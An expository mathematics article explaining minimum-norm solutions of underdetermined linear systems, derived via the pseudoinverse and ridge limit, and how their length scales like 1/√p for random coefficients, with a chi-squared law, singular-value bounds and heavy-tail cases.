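# Minimum-norm solutions of underdetermined random linear systems and how their size scales with dimension

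## What is the minimum-norm solution of an underdetermined system?

A system of linear equations is underdetermined when it has fewer equations than unknowns. Such a system usually has infinitely many solutions, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared unknowns. Geometrically, the solutions form a flat sheet, and the minimum-norm solution is the point on that sheet nearest the origin. Engineers use it to choose the smallest of many control inputs that would work. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study it because it is one of the simplest examples of a model with more adjustable parameters than data points. When the coefficients are random and the number of unknowns p grows while the number of equations n stays fixed, the length of the minimum-norm solution falls roughly like 1/√p.

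### The set of solutions

We write the system as Xθ = y, where X is a table of coefficients with n rows and p columns, θ is the list of p unknowns, and y is the list of n right-hand sides. Each row of X holds the coefficients of one equation.

An underdetermined system can have no solution, as when it contains both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. A solution exists for every y if the rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. When p is at least n, coefficients drawn independently from a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian give linearly independent rows with probability one, so we assume linearly independent rows below unless stated otherwise.

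If θ₀ and θ are both solutions, then X(θ − θ₀) = y − y = 0, so their difference lies in the null space of X, the set of all vectors z with Xz = 0. Conversely, adding any null-space vector to θ₀ gives another solution, because it leaves Xθ₀ unchanged. The full set of solutions is therefore θ₀ plus the null space. Each independent equation removes one of the p dimensions, so n of them leave a solution set of dimension p − n. This set is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and it need not pass through the origin. Boyd (2012), in the Stanford engineering lecture *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, treats these p − n dimensions as freedom that a designer can use for a further goal, such as making the solution short.

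### The shortest solution

The row space of X is the set of all combinations of its rows. Each can be written as Xᵀa, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged and a is a list of n numbers. The row space and null space are perpendicular because, if Xz = 0, then z has zero inner product with every row, and hence with every combination of rows. The standard monograph, *Generalized Inverses* (Ben-Israel and Greville, 2003), proves that the two spaces together span the whole p-dimensional space, so every θ splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part.

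Any two solutions differ by a null-space vector, so all solutions have the same row-space part. Whatever null-space part a solution has only adds to its length. The shortest solution, θ̂, has none, which means that θ̂ = Xᵀa for some a. Putting this into Xθ̂ = y gives

XXᵀa = y,

a system of n equations in n unknowns. The square matrix XXᵀ is invertible: if XXᵀa = 0, then aᵀXXᵀa = ‖Xᵀa‖² = 0, so Xᵀa = 0, and independent rows allow this only for a = 0. Hence a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and

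θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Pythagoras' theorem confirms that nothing shorter exists. For any solution θ, the vector θ̂ lies in the row space and θ − θ̂ lies in the null space, so the two meet at a right angle and

‖θ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖θ − θ̂‖².

The last term is positive unless θ = θ̂, so the shortest solution is also unique.

The equation x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9 is small enough to solve by hand. Its only row is X = (1, 2, 2), so XXᵀ = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the formula gives θ̂ = (1, 2, 2) × 9/9 = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Another solution is (9, 0, 0). It differs from θ̂ by (8, −2, −2), which is in the null space because 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. This difference has squared length 64 + 4 + 4 = 72, and adding the squared length of θ̂ gives 9 + 72 = 81, the squared length of (9, 0, 0). The solutions form a plane, and (1, 2, 2) is the foot of the perpendicular from the origin to that plane.

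Boyd's example has two equations and ten unknowns. Ten constant forces act in turn, for one unit of time each, on a unit mass initially at rest. The equations require the mass to end at rest, one unit of distance from where it started. In the minimum-norm solution, the forces fall in equal steps from about +0.055 to −0.055, and the vector of forces has norm 0.110. Pushing only in the first interval and braking only in the last would require forces of ±1/9, giving a norm of 0.157. The minimum-norm solution instead uses all the unknowns that can contribute, in proportion to how much each contributes.

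The length itself has a compact formula. Multiplying θ̂ by its own transpose gives

‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

However large p is, the length depends on X only through the n by n matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of rows. Nearly parallel rows with different right-hand sides produce long solutions. For example, the shortest solution of the equations x₁ = 0 and x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 1, in three unknowns, is (0, 10, 0), although no number in the system is larger than 1.

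### The pseudoinverse and the ridge limit

The matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X, written X⁺, so θ̂ = X⁺y. Eliakim Hastings Moore described the pseudoinverse in 1920, but his notation was so difficult that his work was already being forgotten during his lifetime, as Ben-Israel recounts in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse* (2002). Arne Bjerhammar rediscovered it in 1951 and recognized its use in least squares. In 1955, Roger Penrose showed that four matrix equations determine it uniquely.

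Every matrix X has a pseudoinverse X⁺, even when its rows are dependent and (XXᵀ)⁻¹ does not exist. For any X and y, X⁺y is the shortest vector θ that minimizes the error ‖Xθ − y‖ (Higham, 2023, *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?*). When an exact solution exists, the smallest possible error is zero, so X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution.

Ridge regression leads to the same point by another road. It is a standard statistical method that trades some accuracy of fit for smaller unknowns, by minimising

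‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ‖²

for a chosen penalty λ > 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimiser θ_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. One cannot simply put λ = 0 here, because XᵀX is a p by p matrix of rank n and has no inverse. But Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) and (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ are the same matrix, as multiplying out shows, and rearranging that identity turns the minimiser into

θ_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

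This form remains well defined as λ shrinks to zero, and its limit is θ̂. For the equation above, θ_λ = 9/(9 + λ) × (1, 2, 2). A penalty of λ = 1 gives (0.9, 1.8, 1.8), which makes the left-hand side 8.1 instead of 9. A penalty of 0.01 brings it to 8.99.

A bound due to Boyarintsev, given by Ben-Israel and Greville, implies that the distance between θ_λ and θ̂ is at most λ‖y‖/s³, where s² is the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. In the example s = 3, so the bound is λ/3; at λ = 1 the true distance is 0.3. When the rows are nearly parallel, s is close to zero and the bound becomes very weak, so even a slight penalty can change the answer a good deal. Because θ_λ approaches θ̂ as λ goes to zero, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses "ridgeless" as another name for minimum-norm least squares.

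### What "shortest" depends on

Euclidean length is one way to measure the size of a solution, and a different measure can give a different minimum-norm solution. If size means the sum of absolute values, (1, 2, 2) has size 5, while (0, 4.5, 0) solves the same equation with size 4.5. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, note that closed formulas are available when the norm comes from an inner product, as Euclidean length does, but generally not otherwise. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the overwhelming majority of analyses of the Euclidean case start from the explicit formula for the solution θ̂, and many of their techniques do not extend to other norms.

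The minimum-norm solution also depends on the units of the unknowns. If x₁ is measured in units ten times as large, its coefficient becomes 10 and the equation reads 10u₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9. The shortest solution is now about (0.83, 0.17, 0.17), which is (8.3, 0.17, 0.17) in the old units. Almost all the weight has moved to the first unknown, even though the equation is equivalent, because an unknown whose column has large entries can contribute a lot to the right-hand side while staying small. Any claim about how the length of θ̂ changes with p therefore needs a fixed scale for the entries of X, which here have variance 1.

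### The same algebra as a learning problem

In machine learning, each row of X is a data point and each column is a feature, a number recorded for every data point. For example, a row might hold a house's floor area and age, with its sale price as the matching entry of y. The unknowns θ are weights, and the prediction for a new data point x is xᵀθ. The model is linear in its weights, but its predictions need not be linear in the raw measurements, because the features can be any fixed functions of them. If the rows are random draws from some population, X is a random design. If the features are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, the design is isotropic.

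The usual assumption about the labels is

y = Xθ* + ε,

where θ* holds the true weights and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each entry. A weight vector that solves Xθ = y exactly fits every training example, noise included, and statisticians call this interpolation. With independent rows it first becomes possible for arbitrary labels at p = n, the interpolation threshold, where exactly one solution exists. Beyond the threshold the model is overparameterised, and it can fit any labels whatever, even random ones. Zero training error then reveals nothing about whether the model has learned anything.

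The data determine an interpolating solution only up to adding a vector in the null space, and Kur and Pathak stress that the choice among these solutions can dramatically change prediction quality. The minimum-norm solution is a common choice, partly because gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, converges to it when the weights start at zero.

To compare solutions one needs a measure of error on new data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, define the excess risk of a weight vector θ as

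R(θ) = E[(y − xᵀθ)² − (y − xᵀθ*)²],

where (x, y) is now a single fresh data point with its label and E is the average over such points. It is the expected squared error beyond what even the true weights would incur. Substituting y = xᵀθ* + ε and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, which leaves

R(θ) = E[(xᵀ(θ − θ*))²] = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*),

with Σ = E[xxᵀ], the covariance matrix of features that have mean zero. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) works with the excess risk in this second form. For an isotropic design with variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix, and the excess risk is simply the squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones.

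Applied to the minimum-norm solution, the formula for θ̂ gives

θ̂ = X⁺Xθ* + X⁺ε.

The matrix X⁺X projects onto the row space, so θ̂ recovers the row-space part of the true weights θ* and replaces their null-space part with zero. It also fits all of the noise, which adds an error of X⁺ε. The two errors are perpendicular because the first lies in the null space and the second in the row space. In the isotropic case, the excess risk is therefore, by Pythagoras, the squared length of the null-space part of θ* plus ‖X⁺ε‖².

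The small example can serve as a training set with one data point, x = (1, 2, 2). Suppose the true weights are (9, 0, 0) and noise of 1.8 raises the label from 9 to 10.8. The minimum-norm solution is then (1.2, 2.4, 2.4), and its squared distance from the true weights is 72.36. The null-space part of the true weights, which can't be recovered from this one data point, contributes 72, and the noise contributes 0.36. If the true weights had been (1, 2, 2), the label would have been the same, but the squared distance would have been only 0.36.

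The noise term X⁺ε is the minimum-norm solution of Xθ = ε, the shortest θ that fits the noise exactly. In an isotropic design, the error from fitting noise is therefore the squared length of this θ.

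## How long is the minimum-norm solution when the coefficients are random?

A single equation, xᵀθ = y, shows how the solution's length scales with the number of coefficients, p. Let the coefficients be independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The minimum-norm solution is θ̂ = xy/‖x‖², so its length is |y|/‖x‖. The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of p independent squared standard Gaussians, so it has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, written χ²ₚ. Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). For p = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 141, or 1.4% of the mean. For large p, the length of θ̂ is therefore close to |y|/√p.

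The exact law for n equations has the same form. Suppose that the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians, that p is at least n, and that y is either fixed or random but independent of X. Then, with k = p − n + 1,

‖θ̂‖² = ‖y‖² / χ²ₖ,

where the equals sign means that, for any given y, the two sides have the same distribution. For example, the shortest solution of 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns has the same distribution of lengths as the shortest solution of one equation in 901 unknowns with right-hand side ‖y‖.

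### Proof of the law

Let Q be an n by n rotation that carries y onto the first axis, so that Qy = (‖y‖, 0, …, 0). Because Q is invertible, the system QXθ = Qy has the same solutions as Xθ = y, and therefore the same shortest one. The entries of QX are again independent standard Gaussians. This is because each column of X is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians, and the density of such a vector depends only on its length, which a rotation preserves. This step requires y, and therefore Q, to be independent of X. Labels that carry a true signal, y = Xθ* + ε, depend on X, so only their noise part ε follows the law.

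If the rotated rows are g₁, …, gₙ, the first equation is g₁ᵀθ = ‖y‖ and the other n − 1 equations are gᵢᵀθ = 0. Every solution, including θ̂, therefore lies in the space V of vectors perpendicular to g₂, …, gₙ, which has dimension p − n + 1.

Only the first equation remains inside V. The vector g₁ is the sum of its projection h onto V and a remainder that has zero inner product with every θ in V, so the equation becomes hᵀθ = ‖y‖. As in the one-equation case, its shortest solution has length ‖y‖/‖h‖.

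We still need the distribution of ‖h‖. The rows g₂, …, gₙ determine V, and g₁ is independent of them, so we can hold V fixed while g₁ varies. In an orthonormal basis aligned with V, the coordinates of g₁ are still p independent standard Gaussians, and projecting g₁ onto V keeps p − n + 1 of them. The sum of their squares is ‖h‖², which is therefore chi-squared with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. This proves the law.

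Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, prove the same fact in matrix form. When y = (1, 0, …, 0), ‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y equals the top-left entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which they show is distributed as 1/χ²ₖ. Their proof also projects one Gaussian vector onto the space perpendicular to the others.

### The mean, and the spike at p = n

The mean of ‖θ̂‖² follows from the mean of 1/χ²ₖ. The chi-squared density at t is proportional to t^(k/2 − 1) e^(−t/2). Dividing by t lowers the exponent by one, which gives the density for k − 2 degrees of freedom apart from its normalising constant. The ratio of the two constants is 1/(k − 2). Since k − 2 = p − n − 1,

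E‖θ̂‖² = ‖y‖²/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

When p = n or p = n + 1 (k = 1 or k = 2), the integral diverges at t = 0, so the mean is infinite.

In the proof, very long solutions arise when h is close to zero. At p = n the space V is a line, and h is the component of g₁ along that line, a single Gaussian number. If this number is 0.01, the solution must have length 100‖y‖ to satisfy the first equation. The length exceeds 10‖y‖ whenever the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens in about 8% of draws. At p = n + 1, two independent Gaussians must both be close to zero, and the chance of a solution that long drops to 0.5%. With ten more unknowns than equations, eleven Gaussians must all be close to zero, and the chance is below one in 10¹⁵.

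At p = n the median length is about 1.5‖y‖, even though the mean is infinite. When p = n or p = n + 1, rare, enormous solutions dominate the average of ‖θ̂‖², so the average in a simulation never settles, however many systems it draws. The survey *Finding structure with randomness* (2009) gives a formula for the negative moments of a chi-squared variable, which shows that the mean of ‖θ̂‖^(2q) is finite exactly when 2q is less than p − n + 1. The length therefore has a finite mean from p = n + 1, where it equals about 1.25‖y‖. The squared length has a finite mean from p = n + 2 and a finite variance from p = n + 4.

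The table gives the solution's squared norm for n = 100 equations with ‖y‖² = 100, which corresponds to right-hand sides of typical size 1.

| Unknowns p | Degrees of freedom | Median of ‖θ̂‖² | Mean of ‖θ̂‖² | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 220 | infinite | – |
| 101 | 2 | 72.1 | infinite | – |
| 102 | 3 | 42.3 | 100 | infinite |
| 110 | 11 | 9.67 | 11.1 | 53% |
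| 200 | 101 | 0.997 | 1.01 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1.4% |

Near the threshold, adding a few unknowns greatly reduces the mean. Going from 102 to 110 unknowns cuts it ninefold, because p − n − 1 rises from 1 to 9. Far from the threshold, p − n − 1 is nearly proportional to p, so the mean squared norm falls roughly as 1/p. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknowns cuts it elevenfold, close to the tenfold cut that exact 1/p scaling would give.

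The norm also rises as p approaches n from below. With fewer unknowns than equations, X⁺y is the least-squares fit. Its mean squared length, for y independent of X, is (p/n)‖y‖²/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2. With n = 100 and ‖y‖² = 100, this is 1.02 at 50 unknowns, 10 at 90 and 98 at 98. Up to p = n, each added unknown lets the fit follow y more closely, but the unknowns take larger and larger values. Beyond p = n, the fit is already exact, and adding an unknown cannot increase the minimum norm, because the old solution still works with the new unknown set to zero.

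### How tightly the norm concentrates

A mean says little if individual draws scatter widely around it. For one right-hand side, the exact variances in *Gaussian Critical-Threshold Instability in Real Phase Retrieval* (2026) give a ratio of standard deviation to mean, for ‖θ̂‖², of

√(2/(p − n − 3)).

The last column of the table comes from this formula. When p − n is large, the relative scatter of the length itself is about half as large.

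For a given ‖y‖, the predictability of the norm depends only on the gap p − n, because the averaging that steadies the norm is over the p − n + 1 coordinates of h. Systems of 10 equations in 910 unknowns and 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns therefore have equally predictable norms, and even a single equation is enough if it has many unknowns. If y is itself random, the scatter of ‖y‖² adds to the scatter of the solution's squared norm. For 100 independent Gaussian right-hand sides, this added relative scatter is about 14%, however many unknowns there are.

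### The inverse Wishart matrix and the pseudoinverse

When X has independent standard Gaussian entries, the matrix XXᵀ has what is called a Wishart distribution, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹ an inverse Wishart distribution. Taking means in ‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives

yᵀ E[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] y = ‖y‖²/(p − n − 1)

for every fixed y. Only one symmetric matrix satisfies this for all y, so

E[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] = I/(p − n − 1).

This is the standard formula for the inverse Wishart mean, and it is equivalent to the formula for the mean squared norm. Noise with variance σ² in each of n labels has mean squared length nσ², so with an isotropic design, fitting it exactly adds nσ²/(p − n − 1) to the excess risk on average. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) use the same inverse Wishart mean in *Two models of double descent for weak features* to derive the peak in test error at p = n.

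The same argument gives the mean squared Frobenius norm of the whole pseudoinverse X⁺. Its i-th column is the minimum-norm solution for a right-hand side with 1 in equation i and 0 elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm ‖X⁺‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of X⁺, so it equals the sum of the squared lengths of n minimum-norm solutions. Each squared length has mean 1/(p − n − 1), so the total has mean n/(p − n − 1), which *Finding structure with randomness* also obtains from the inverse Wishart distribution. This norm matters for noise because, for fixed X, the mean of ‖X⁺ε‖² over the noise is exactly σ²‖X⁺‖²_F.

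Summing over n right-hand sides averages out some of the variation in individual solutions. For n = 100 and p = 200, the variances and covariances in *Gaussian Critical-Threshold Instability in Real Phase Retrieval* imply a relative standard deviation of 2.0% for ‖X⁺‖²_F, compared with 14% for a single solution. At p = 1,000, with n still 100, the figures are 0.5% and 4.7%. If n and p grow in a fixed proportion, the relative standard deviation shrinks like 1/p for the sum and like 1/√p for a single solution.

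Two theorems directly bound the probability of rare large deviations, which variances alone do not rule out. The first, in *Finding structure with randomness*, shows that if p − n is at least 4, then ‖X⁺‖²_F exceeds 12tn/(p − n) with probability at most 4t^(−(p − n)/2) for any t ≥ 1. This bound decays as a power of t, and the law for a single solution shows that exponential decay is impossible. The probability that ‖θ̂‖² exceeds s falls like s^(−(p − n + 1)/2) for large s, and ‖X⁺‖²_F is at least as large as the squared length of any one of its columns.

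The second theorem, from Dokmanić and Gribonval (2018), *Concentration of the Frobenius Norm of Generalized Matrix Inverses*, covers small deviations. When the ratio n/p stays near some δ below 1, (p/n)‖X⁺‖²_F concentrates around a value that tends to 1/(1 − δ). The probability of a relative deviation larger than ε is at most a multiple of (p/ε)e^(−Cpε⁴), where C depends on δ. Because ε is raised to the fourth power, the bound is useful only for deviations larger than roughly p^(−1/4), which is 10% at p = 10,000. The exact variance gives a far smaller spread, with a relative standard deviation of about 0.04% for 5,000 equations and 10,000 unknowns. Dokmanić and Gribonval attribute the fourth power to their method of proof and leave open whether a finer analysis would improve it. In their simulations, the limit also held for several kinds of non-Gaussian entries.

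### The size of a single coordinate

The length of θ̂ and the size of its entries shrink at different rates. If the right-hand sides have typical size 1, then ‖y‖² is about n, and for p much larger than n the length of θ̂ is about √(n/p). Its p coordinates share this length evenly on average. Rotating the p-dimensional space of unknowns leaves the distribution of X unchanged and rotates θ̂ along with it, so θ̂ is equally likely to point in any direction. A typical coordinate is therefore the length divided by √p, or

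√n/p.

Multiplying the number of unknowns by ten thus divides a typical coordinate by about ten, but the length only by about √10 ≈ 3.2. In the example with 100 equations, going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknowns reduces the length from about 0.33 to 0.10 and a typical coordinate from 0.011 to 0.0010. Even the largest of the 10,000 coordinates is usually only about four times the typical one, because a vector with a uniformly random direction has nearly Gaussian coordinates. Saying that the unknowns "hardly need to move" can refer to either the length or the typical coordinate, which differ by a factor of 100 at 10,000 unknowns.

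### Solutions confined to a sphere

The same law determines when a random underdetermined system has a solution θ of a prescribed length, so that θ lies on a given sphere around the origin. Physicists first approached this problem with much more complicated methods.

Vivo (2024), in *Random Linear Systems with Quadratic Constraints*, starts from a small example with two equations in three unknowns,

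x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = b₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = b₂,

and requires x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 3. Without the last condition there is a solution for every b₁ and b₂. With it, the right-hand sides must be small enough. For this system the formula for the minimum norm gives

‖θ̂‖² = (6b₁² − 4b₁b₂ + 3b₂²)/14,

and the range of b₁ and b₂ that Vivo finds is exactly the range where this is at most 3. With b₁ = b₂ = 2 the squared minimum norm is 1.43 and the sphere contains solutions. With b₁ = b₂ = 3 it is 3.21, and the sphere contains none.

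Every solution has the form θ̂ + z, where z lies in the null space, and its squared length is ‖θ̂‖² + ‖z‖². When p exceeds n, z can have any length, so there are solutions at every distance from the origin from ‖θ̂‖ upwards and none closer. A sphere of radius R centered at the origin therefore contains a solution exactly when ‖θ̂‖ ≤ R.

The random version of the problem grew out of least-squares fitting with a vector of fixed length, a task known in factor analysis as the oblique Procrustes problem. The coefficients are independent Gaussians with variance 1/p, the right-hand sides are independent Gaussians with variance s², and the sphere has squared radius p. Fyodorov and Tublin (2019), in *Counting stationary points of the loss function*, studied the smallest value that the loss ½‖Xθ − y‖² takes on the sphere. For more equations than unknowns they found that, in large systems, this minimum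 divided by p approaches

½(√((n/p)(1 + s²)) − 1)².

The expression reaches zero at n/p = 1/(1 + s²), which is below 1 and so outside the range of that derivation. In *Optimization landscape in the simplest constrained random least-square problem* (2021), the same pair extended the formula down to that point with the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics, and concluded that a system is typically solvable on the sphere only if n/p is below 1/(1 + s²).

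The chi-squared law gives this threshold in a few lines and without heuristics. Coefficients with variance 1/p are standard Gaussians divided by √p, so the minimum-norm solution is √p times longer than before:

‖θ̂‖² = p‖y‖²/χ²ₖ, with k = p − n + 1.

In a large system ‖y‖² is close to ns², and χ²ₖ is close to p − n. The squared minimum norm is therefore about p × ns²/(p − n). It stays within the squared radius p when ns² ≤ p − n, which rearranges to

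n/p ≤ 1/(1 + s²).

The shortest solution reaches the sphere at a threshold value of n/p, which is 1/2 when s² = 1. For the same s², the squared minimum norm is about p/3 with a quarter as many equations as unknowns, which puts the shortest solution well inside the sphere, and about 3p with three quarters as many, which puts every solution outside. Larger right-hand sides increase the minimum norm and so lower the threshold, to 1/10 for s² = 9.

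The law also gives the exact chance of a solution in a finite system. Since ‖y‖² is distributed as s²χ²ₙ, this is the probability that s²χ²ₙ is at most an independent χ²ₖ. For 1,000 unknowns and s² = 1, the chance is about 99% with 450 equations, 51% with 500 and 1% with 550.

Vivo calls the range between the threshold and p = n weakly under-complete. In this range, the system has infinitely many solutions but typically none on the sphere. The best point on the sphere can still nearly solve the system. For s² = 1 and n/p = 3/4, Fyodorov and Tublin's formula gives a minimum loss of about 0.025 per unknown, which is 7% of the loss at θ = 0.

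Below the threshold, the solutions on the large sphere form a smaller sphere, centred on θ̂, with squared radius p − ‖θ̂‖². This smaller sphere shrinks to a point as the minimum norm approaches the large sphere's radius. Nonlinear equations can produce more complicated solution sets. In *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, Kent-Dobias (2024) replaces the linear equations with random polynomial ones and computes the average Euler characteristic of the solution set, a number that describes its topology. Kent-Dobias finds five regimes, determined by the ratio of equations to unknowns, the target value of the equations and the variances of their coefficients.

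## Why an inverse square root, and when does the rule change?

The exact chi-squared law requires Gaussian coefficients, but the exponent has a simpler explanation that covers many other cases. With a single equation, the solution's length is |y| divided by the length of the row x. The row's length is about √p, so the solution's length is about |y|/√p. With several equations, the solution's length also depends on the angles between the rows.

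### Nearly perpendicular rows

Suppose first that the n rows are exactly perpendicular and that each has length √p. Then XXᵀ = pI, and the formula for the minimum-norm solution becomes θ̂ = Xᵀy/p. This is a sum of n steps, one along each row, and the i-th step has length |yᵢ|/√p. A step along one row has no effect on the other equations, because their rows are perpendicular to it. The steps are also perpendicular to each other, so their squared lengths add:

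‖θ̂‖² = (y₁² + … + yₙ²)/p = ‖y‖²/p.

Random rows in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. The lecture notes *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) show that if two rows are independent, and each has p uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, then the squared length of each row and the square of their inner product all have mean p. The inner product is therefore typically about √p in size, and the cosine of the angle between the rows is about 1/√p. For p = 10,000, the cosine is about 0.01, which puts the angle about half a degree from a right angle.

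The perpendicular calculation can fail even when every pair of rows is nearly perpendicular, because a row can overlap slightly with each of many others. In 10,000 dimensions, any two Gaussian rows are equally close to perpendicular whether there are 100 rows or 10,000, yet with 10,000 rows (p = n) the mean squared norm is infinite. The notes estimate the combined effect of the overlaps by treating the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ/p as independent numbers of size 1/√p. An n by n matrix of such numbers can stretch a vector by a factor of order √(n/p). So when p is much larger than n, XXᵀ/p is close to the identity and the perpendicular calculation is nearly right. The entries are not independent, but the notes then prove the same estimate for rows of length exactly √p with tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

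### The singular values of X

The singular values s₁, …, sₙ of X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. If u₁, …, uₙ are the matching eigenvectors, each of length 1, then

‖θ̂‖² = (u₁ᵀy)²/s₁² + … + (uₙᵀy)²/sₙ².

The numerators add up to ‖y‖², so the largest and smallest singular values bracket the norm:

‖y‖/s_max ≤ ‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖y‖/s_min.

For Gaussian coefficients, a theorem of Gordon shows that the mean of s_min is at least √p − √n and the mean of s_max is at most √p + √n. In any single matrix, all n singular values lie between √p − √n − t and √p + √n + t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/2).

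With n = 100 and p = 10,000, the singular values lie roughly between 90 and 110. If ‖y‖ = 10, the norm of the solution is between 10/110 ≈ 0.091 and 10/90 ≈ 0.111. Allowing a margin of t = 3 widens the range to 0.088 to 0.115, and the norm lies in this range with probability at least 97%. As p grows with n fixed, √n becomes negligible compared with √p, and both ends of the range approach ‖y‖/√p.

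This bracket holds for every y at once, including a y that depends on X. It therefore covers labels that carry a true signal, which the chi-squared law does not, but it is wider. When y is independent of X, the norm in this example is about 0.1005, with a scatter of only 0.7%.

The Marchenko–Pastur law explains the difference. It describes how the eigenvalues τ of XXᵀ/p spread out when n and p grow with a fixed ratio z = n/p below 1. Their density is

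√((R − τ)(τ − r)) / (2πzτ), for τ between r = (1 − √z)² and R = (1 + √z)².

The average of 1/τ under this density is 1/(1 − z). When y is independent of X, its direction is unrelated to the eigenvectors, so this average applies and ‖θ̂‖² is close to ‖y‖²/(p − n). Only a y that points along an extreme eigenvector reaches either end of the bracket. The direction of y matters more when p is a small multiple of n. At p = 4n, the singular values run from about √p/2 to 3√p/2, so two right-hand sides of equal length can have minimum-norm solutions whose lengths differ by a factor of three.

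### What the coefficients must satisfy

If n is fixed and only p grows, the inverse square root rule holds when the coefficients are independent draws from any one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ/p is an average of p squared coefficients, and each off-diagonal entry is an average of p products of independent coefficients. By the law of large numbers, these averages tend to 1 and 0, so XXᵀ/p tends to the identity and p‖θ̂‖² tends to ‖y‖².

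Even the zero mean affects only the constant. If the coefficients have mean μ and variance 1, all rows lean in a common direction and the off-diagonal entries tend to μ². The limit of p‖θ̂‖² is then

‖y‖² − μ²(y₁ + … + yₙ)²/(1 + nμ²).

For labels that sum to zero, this is still ‖y‖². For n identical labels, it is ‖y‖²/(1 + nμ²), because a component along the common direction contributes to all the equations.

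When n grows in proportion to p, the two ends of the bracket require different assumptions about the coefficients. The classical theorem of Bai and Yin shows that s_min/√p and s_max/√p converge to 1 − √(n/p) and 1 + √(n/p) if the coefficients have a finite fourth moment, meaning that the average of their fourth power is finite. Tikhomirov (2014), in *The limit of the smallest singular value of random matrices*, proved that the limit for s_min requires only a finite variance. But without a finite fourth moment, s_max/√p is almost surely unbounded, as *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration* (2013) notes.

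The upper limit on the solution's length therefore holds under much heavier tails than the lower limit does. Intuitively, an equation with an enormous coefficient can be satisfied by a small value of the corresponding unknown. For noise, the result for the average squared length also holds under heavy tails. The Marchenko–Pastur law needs only a finite variance, and together with Tikhomirov's theorem it implies that the average of ‖X⁺ε‖² over the noise approaches σ²n/(p − n).

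Infinite variance changes the exponent. Suppose the chance that a coefficient exceeds t in size falls like t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. A few of the largest coefficients then dominate ‖x‖², and ‖x‖ grows like p^(1/α), faster than √p. *The smallest singular value for rectangular random matrices with Lévy entries* (2024) uses the same scaling, dividing the entries of an n by n matrix by n^(1/α). The solution of a single equation therefore shrinks like p^(−1/α). For the Cauchy distribution, where α = 1, ten times as many unknowns make the solution about ten times shorter, compared with about 3.2 times when the variance is finite. The solution's length also stays unpredictable however large p is, because it depends on the few largest coefficients.

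Dependence between the coefficients of one row can break the rule even when they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* gives two examples:

- Each row is zero with probability 1/2, and otherwise points in a random direction with length √(2p). Among n rows, at least one is zero with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and an equation with a zero row has no solution unless its right-hand side is also zero. Adding unknowns does not help.
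- Each row has a single non-zero coefficient, √p, in a random position. If all the positions differ, the rows are perpendicular and the norm is exactly ‖y‖/√p. If two rows share a position and have different right-hand sides, there is no solution. For p = 10,000, some pair shares a position with probability 39% when n = 100 and 99% when n = 300.

In the first example the row lengths vary too much, and in the second the overlaps are too uneven. Independent coefficients with light tails avoid both problems, even near the interpolation threshold. For them, the notes show that s_min is below δ(√p − √(n − 1)) with probability at most (Cδ)^(p − n + 1) + cᵖ, where C and c < 1 depend on the distribution. The exponent p − n + 1 is the number of degrees of freedom in the Gaussian law. The term cᵖ allows for discrete coefficients such as random signs, which make two rows identical with a tiny positive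 probability.

This insensitivity to the distribution is specific to Euclidean length. Dokmanić and Gribonval's Gaussian limit for the pseudoinverse also held for other kinds of coefficients. When they tested a similar formula for the generalised inverse with the smallest sum of absolute entries, it fitted those coefficients less well and failed completely for random signs.

### The units of the features

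All of this assumes coefficients of variance 1. Many authors give them variance 1/p instead, as in the sphere problem, so that each row has length about 1 whatever the dimension. The solution is then √p times longer, and the mean squared norm for Gaussian coefficients becomes

p‖y‖²/(p − n − 1).

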